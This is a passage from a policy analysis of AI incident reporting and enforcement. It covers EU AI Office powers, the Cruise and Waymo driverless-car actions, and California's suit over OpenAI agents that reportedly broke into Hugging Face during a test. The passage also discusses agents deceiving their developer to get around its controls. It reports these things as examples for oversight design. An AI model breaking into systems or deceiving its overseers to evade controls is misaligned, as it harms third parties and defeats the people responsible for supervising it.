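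Legal exposure is the most difficult objection, because a report that a dose could have killed a child might help the family of a child harmed later to sue. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant could still try to use the facts in the report. Fear of this might lead lawyers to remove useful detail from reports, or discourage staff from looking for near misses. Aviation addresses this by investigating near misses under a no-blame principle. If the same principle were extended to AI, a company could try to shelter evidence of negligence by putting it in a report. To limit this, the law could protect the report but leave the underlying logs and decision records available to courts.

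The case for reporting seems strong for a short list of grave near misses and weak for everything else. A workable starting point would be the assistant's level 1 trigger, which applies when a clinician has confirmed that an answer could have killed or seriously injured the user. For less serious cases, a quarterly total with an explanation of how the company searched for them would give an authority most of the benefit for much less work.

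### What European authorities can do themselves

A national authority that receives a report under Article 73 must take appropriate measures within seven days. EU product law lets it require the provider to correct a product, restrict its sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. If the system runs on the provider's own servers, switching it off does both. Recalling an open-weight model may be impossible.

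If the same company built both the assistant and its underlying model, the Commission's AI Office would handle most of the assistant's supervision. The European Parliament and Council gave the Office this role in the 2026 amendment, with exceptions such as AI in medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's supervision report serious incidents to it instead of a national authority. The Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, seal documents, and order the company to explain its system or preserve data. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules.

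The Office can enforce an order with daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, the maximum would be €500,000 a day. A company that earned more than that by keeping a forbidden feature running might pay the penalties for a while, though it would also risk separate fines.

These powers take time to use. Before the Office formally finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and respect the company's rights of defence. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a system, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Its powers also depend on a breach of the Act. The Act places few duties on an assistant that isn't high-risk, so Release 42 could give dangerous medical advice without clearly breaching any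 of them.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the measures available since August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when discussions prove insufficient. This approach may work well when documents are missing, but it would suit a dangerous release only if the company had already restricted the model.

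### Driverless cars: Cruise and Waymo

California has been quicker to intervene with driverless cars, partly because an operator needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The department can stop the cars by suspending the permit, without first winning a court case.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

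Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the department's suspension order, the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country.

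Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole recording but that internet problems had probably interfered. Staff had intended to rely on the video alone and didn't point out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of submitting a false report. In December that year General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

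The suspension came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV obtained the full video. Until then, the regulator was judging the car on an incomplete account. A duty to hand over the entire recording, with a written list of every movement the car made, would have left less to dispute than a video call did. The case also shows that an authority needs sources other than the company. The AI Office now has confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could provide information about AI models that a company has not reported, as the other agency did for the DMV.

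California's action against Waymo was narrower: on 11 November 2026 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that several of the cars had entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country, for the second time that year. As of 18 November its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

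Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so California intervened over what were in effect near misses. If the state had been allowed to intervene only after an injury, the cars could have stayed on the freeways until one hit a worker.

The state's decision is also compatible with Waymo's good safety record. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all roads, and closed freeways are rare in the data, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle them. Taking every Waymo car off the road might have increased injuries by putting more people in cars with human drivers. Barring the cars from freeways removed the known danger and kept most of the benefit, much as stopping the assistant's answers about doses would.

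A state can restrict cars only within its borders, so the wider pause depended on Waymo. A company that disagreed with the regulator could have kept operating elsewhere. Restrictions may also need to last a while, because a company can identify a fault before it knows how to repair it. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of two recalls Waymo had issued by the end of November still had no fix.

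### California's suit against OpenAI

California has no comparable permit for general AI models that it could suspend. SB 53 relies on civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation and doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services withdraw a model. The state's main remedy is therefore to sue, usually after the damage has occurred.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that claim yet.

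SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody has reported a death or injury, so the law's provisions on loss of control and stolen weights wouldn't apply. The provision on deception might apply, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, materially increased catastrophic risk, and did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute each condition.

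A lawsuit can still change what companies do next. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to stop a test at the first unexplained warning. The case will probably depend on what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack and what they did about it, so the company's alerts and decision records are likely to be central evidence. This could encourage companies to keep better records, or to write less down. Laws that require the records in advance reduce the incentive to write less, because a missing record is then a violation.
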